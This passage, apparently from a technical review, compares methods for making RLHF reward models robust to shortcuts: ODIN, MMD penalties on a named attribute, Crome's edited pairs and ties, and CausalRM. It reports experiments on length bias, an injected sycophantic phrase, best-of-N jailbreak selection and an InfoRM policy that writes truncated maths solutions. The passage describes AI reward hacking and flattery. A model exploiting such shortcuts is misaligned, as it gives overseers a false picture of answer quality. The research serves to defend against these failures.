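The length loss accounted for most of the reduction in the correlation. Adding the orthogonality term changed the correlation only slightly and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, although the paper reports that it led to better policies.

ODIN's scores had a near-zero correlation with length, but the accuracies in the table imply that it still picked the longer answer in about 73% of test pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs. The correlation compares answers to different prompts, so it can be near zero even if the model favors the longer of two answers to the same prompt. ODIN may also be rewarding features that often accompany length, such as detail.

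The policies trained with ODIN also did better. GPT-4 judged their answers to 300 prompts against those of the model from which training had started. Because GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, the researchers compared policies with similar average lengths. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, the best ODIN policies scored higher than the best policies trained with an ordinary reward model, even though those had received more tuning. Eight college students who rated answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's.

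When the trivial feature is measurable, a simpler alternative is to subtract a multiple of the answer's length from its reward during reinforcement learning. This also helped, but less than ODIN did. The researchers ran fewer experiments with it, keeping the other settings matched. Subtraction doesn't require separating the features, so it is a useful baseline for any method that removes a named feature.

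### Penalties on a named attribute

A second head is not essential. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, keep a single score and penalise its dependence on an attribute that the designer names. They sort answers into bins by that attribute, such as short, medium and long, and add

λ × sum over pairs of bins of MMD(scores in one bin, scores in the other)

to the ranking loss. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are, so the penalty is zero when every bin has the same distribution of scores.

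The goal is a reward that would stay the same if only the attribute changed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is necessary for this but not sufficient. Suppose a reward model scores long answers higher on maths questions and short answers higher on other questions, by the same margin. If both kinds of question are equally common in every length bin, the reward distributions match across bins and the penalty is zero, yet changing the length of any answer would change its score.

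They tested an unconditional version of the penalty, which pools all answers, and a conditional version, which treats preferred and rejected answers separately. In one experiment on sycophancy, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. They then trained policies and measured the share of test prompts for which all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase. The share was 92.7% with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

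A small calculation may explain why the conditional version did better. Suppose an ideal reward model gives every preferred answer +1 and every rejected answer −1. Answers with the phrase then average +0.6 and those without it average −0.6, because the phrase accompanies preferred answers four times as often as rejected ones. The unconditional penalty is therefore positive for this ideal model, while the conditional penalty is zero. The same conflict arises whenever a loss forces correlated features to be independent. ODIN's length loss, as printed, also treats preferred and rejected answers separately.

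However, the experiment is a limited test of flattery, because the user suggests the correct answer in every prompt and "Yes, you are right" is therefore true. The penalty can remove this stock phrase, but the experiment does not show that it helps a model contradict a user who is wrong.

Neither version was always better on product, restaurant and film reviews. The policy had to classify reviews as positive or negative, and the training data linked positive reviews to one concept, such as food. The table averages results over three concepts per dataset. Each cell gives percent accuracy on reviews that mention the concept, then the average size of the bias, where zero is best.

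| Reviews | Ordinary reward model | Conditional penalty | Unconditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1, 13.9 | 98.6, 0.6 | 97.7, 3.8 |
| IMDB | 73.9, 18.2 | 57.6, 6.2 | 88.0, 11.7 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0, 9.9 | 82.4, 1.8 | 65.3, 2.3 |

The conditional penalty always left the least bias, but on IMDB it also lowered accuracy by 16 points. In a separate test of discrimination by gender, race and age, the unconditional penalty reduced the average effect of these attributes from 0.121 to 0.058, while the conditional one reduced it to 0.084. A designer who can name the trivial feature therefore still has to choose between conditional and unconditional independence.

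An adversary can replace the MMD. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) trains a network to predict the prompt type from the reward model's representation, while training the representation to make that prediction harder. The paper reports better generalisation to prompts for which the training correlation between prompt type and the objective that determines the reward does not hold.

### Edited pairs of answers

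*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides causal remedies into those that weaken the influence of spurious attributes and those that strengthen the influence of causal attributes. It puts Crome, the method from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, in the second group, although Crome does both.

Crome changes the training data instead of penalising the representation. It adds the two kinds of pairs described earlier, edits to one causal attribute at a time and ties. A language model names the five attributes to edit, such as factuality. The ties come from attaching two answers to an unrelated question, which makes both about equally useless. For a tie, the loss is

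−½ [ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest at d = 0. Since the answers still differ in length, tone and format, the reward model learns that these differences alone earn nothing, and nobody has to list them.

The table shows percent accuracy for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT. RRM, an earlier method, also adds artificial pairs, using answers to other prompts. The second benchmark, reWordBench, is a version of the first with changes such as paraphrases, typos and stray punctuation, most of which preserve the meaning. The Crome researchers rebuilt reWordBench from its published description.

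| Reward model | Data like the training set | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

Crome gains most on tests that differ from the training data and loses about half a point on tests that do not, as one would expect from a model that relies less on shortcuts. Some of the gain depends on the language model that writes the edits. With the weaker Gemma-3-27B-IT in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench.

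An ablation compared causal edits alone with causal edits plus several kinds of tie. Every kind of tie improved on causal edits alone, so teaching a reward model which features matter was not enough to make it ignore the others. Ties on unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the rejected answer to match the preferred one in content while keeping its original style. All the variants included causal edits, so the ablation did not test how well ties work alone.

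### Separation without a named feature

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder problem of splitting a representation without specifying the trivial feature. Its method, CausalRM, computes a causal part and a non-causal part from the language model's feature vector and scores answers using only the causal part. An adversarial loss penalizes information about human preferences in the non-causal part. Other loss terms limit the information in each part and require the two parts together to reconstruct the original vector.

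Yang and colleagues also compared CausalRM with ODIN and the MMD penalty, and specified the trivial feature for the latter two. For the dialogue test, they added a stock phrase to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training answers. If they added it to each answer independently, the preferred answer had the phrase in 94% of the pairs in which only one answer did. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. The figures are accuracies in percent.

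| Reward model | Maths, new datasets | Dialogue, same source | Dialogue, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0 | 59.2 | 53.9 |
| ODIN | 83.2 | 66.7 | 57.5 |
| MMD penalty | 83.6 | 67.1 | 57.9 |
| CausalRM with a single part | 82.5 | 66.8 | 57.3 |
| CausalRM without the adversarial loss | 81.5 | 67.3 | 57.2 |
| CausalRM | 85.6 | 70.6 | 61.2 |

The last two rows are unusually relevant to whether a separation loss helps by itself, because they compare the same architecture with and without the loss, no version recombines anything, and the test data break a known shortcut. The adversarial loss added 3.3 and 4.0 points on dialogue. Splitting the representation without the loss gave almost the same results as not splitting it.

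It is less clear why the loss worked. As with the graph methods, it should push the shortcut, here the stock phrase, into the causal part. One possible explanation, inferred from the architecture, is that the loss also trains the underlying language model and weakens easily read signals, such as a fixed phrase, before the split. The results come from researchers promoting their own method, who had to adapt ODIN to handle a phrase instead of length.

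In the maths experiments, CausalRM's average score varied less with answer length than the baselines' did. The standard deviation across length groups was 0.03, compared with 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN. A reward model that reacted to very little would also have a low standard deviation, but changing the final answer of a solution shifted CausalRM's score more than the baselines'.

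### When length belongs to quality

Complete answers to difficult questions are often longer than incomplete ones, so a loss that removes everything correlated with length also removes some information about quality. ODIN's accuracy fell by 4.4 points on pairs in which people preferred the longer answer and rose by 6.1 points on the other pairs. Overall accuracy fell slightly because the first kind of pair was about twice as common.

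Some of that loss may be harmless, because the test labels come from people who may have favoured length for its own sake, and a reward model that corrects this bias will disagree with them more often. Preference data alone cannot show whether someone chose an answer because it was longer or because it covered more. Human raters preferred ODIN's answers to others of similar length, which suggests that the correction did not damage quality much, but that study used only 60 prompts for each comparison.

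The direction of the bias also varies. In Yang and colleagues' maths experiments, the baseline reward models scored longer solutions lower, so a fixed penalty on length would have made the bias worse.

Crome handles the overlap between causal and trivial features more carefully than a decorrelation penalty does. If an edit makes an answer both clearer and longer, the reward model learns to score it higher for the original question. The same two answers are then labeled a tie under an unrelated question, where the extra length brings no benefit. The model can therefore keep rewarding clarity without rewarding length alone.

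### When the policy exploits something else

ODIN and the MMD penalty protect only against features that someone has named. Crome covers more, but *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* acknowledges that Crome's protection against entirely new kinds of shortcut is uncertain.

In the paper's safety test, stronger selection led to more successful attacks, though the increase was smaller with Crome. A language model wrote N answers to each harmful prompt, and the reward model picked one. As N rose from 2 to 32, the share of successful attacks rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome. The test does not show which feature caused the increase. It could be a trivial feature or a general preference for answers that comply with the request.

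Yang and colleagues give a more dramatic example. They trained a policy on maths problems using InfoRM, an earlier reward model that tries to keep only the information relevant to human preferences, without naming any trivial feature. On five new datasets, the policy's accuracy fell from 80.0% before reinforcement learning to 49.9% after it, while an ordinary reward model raised it to 83.1% and CausalRM to 89.6%. The InfoRM policy wrote truncated solutions, often without the final answer in the required format, so the grader could not find an answer to mark. InfoRM's accuracy on fixed pairs of answers gave little indication of this problem, at 82.5% compared with 83.0% for the ordinary reward model.
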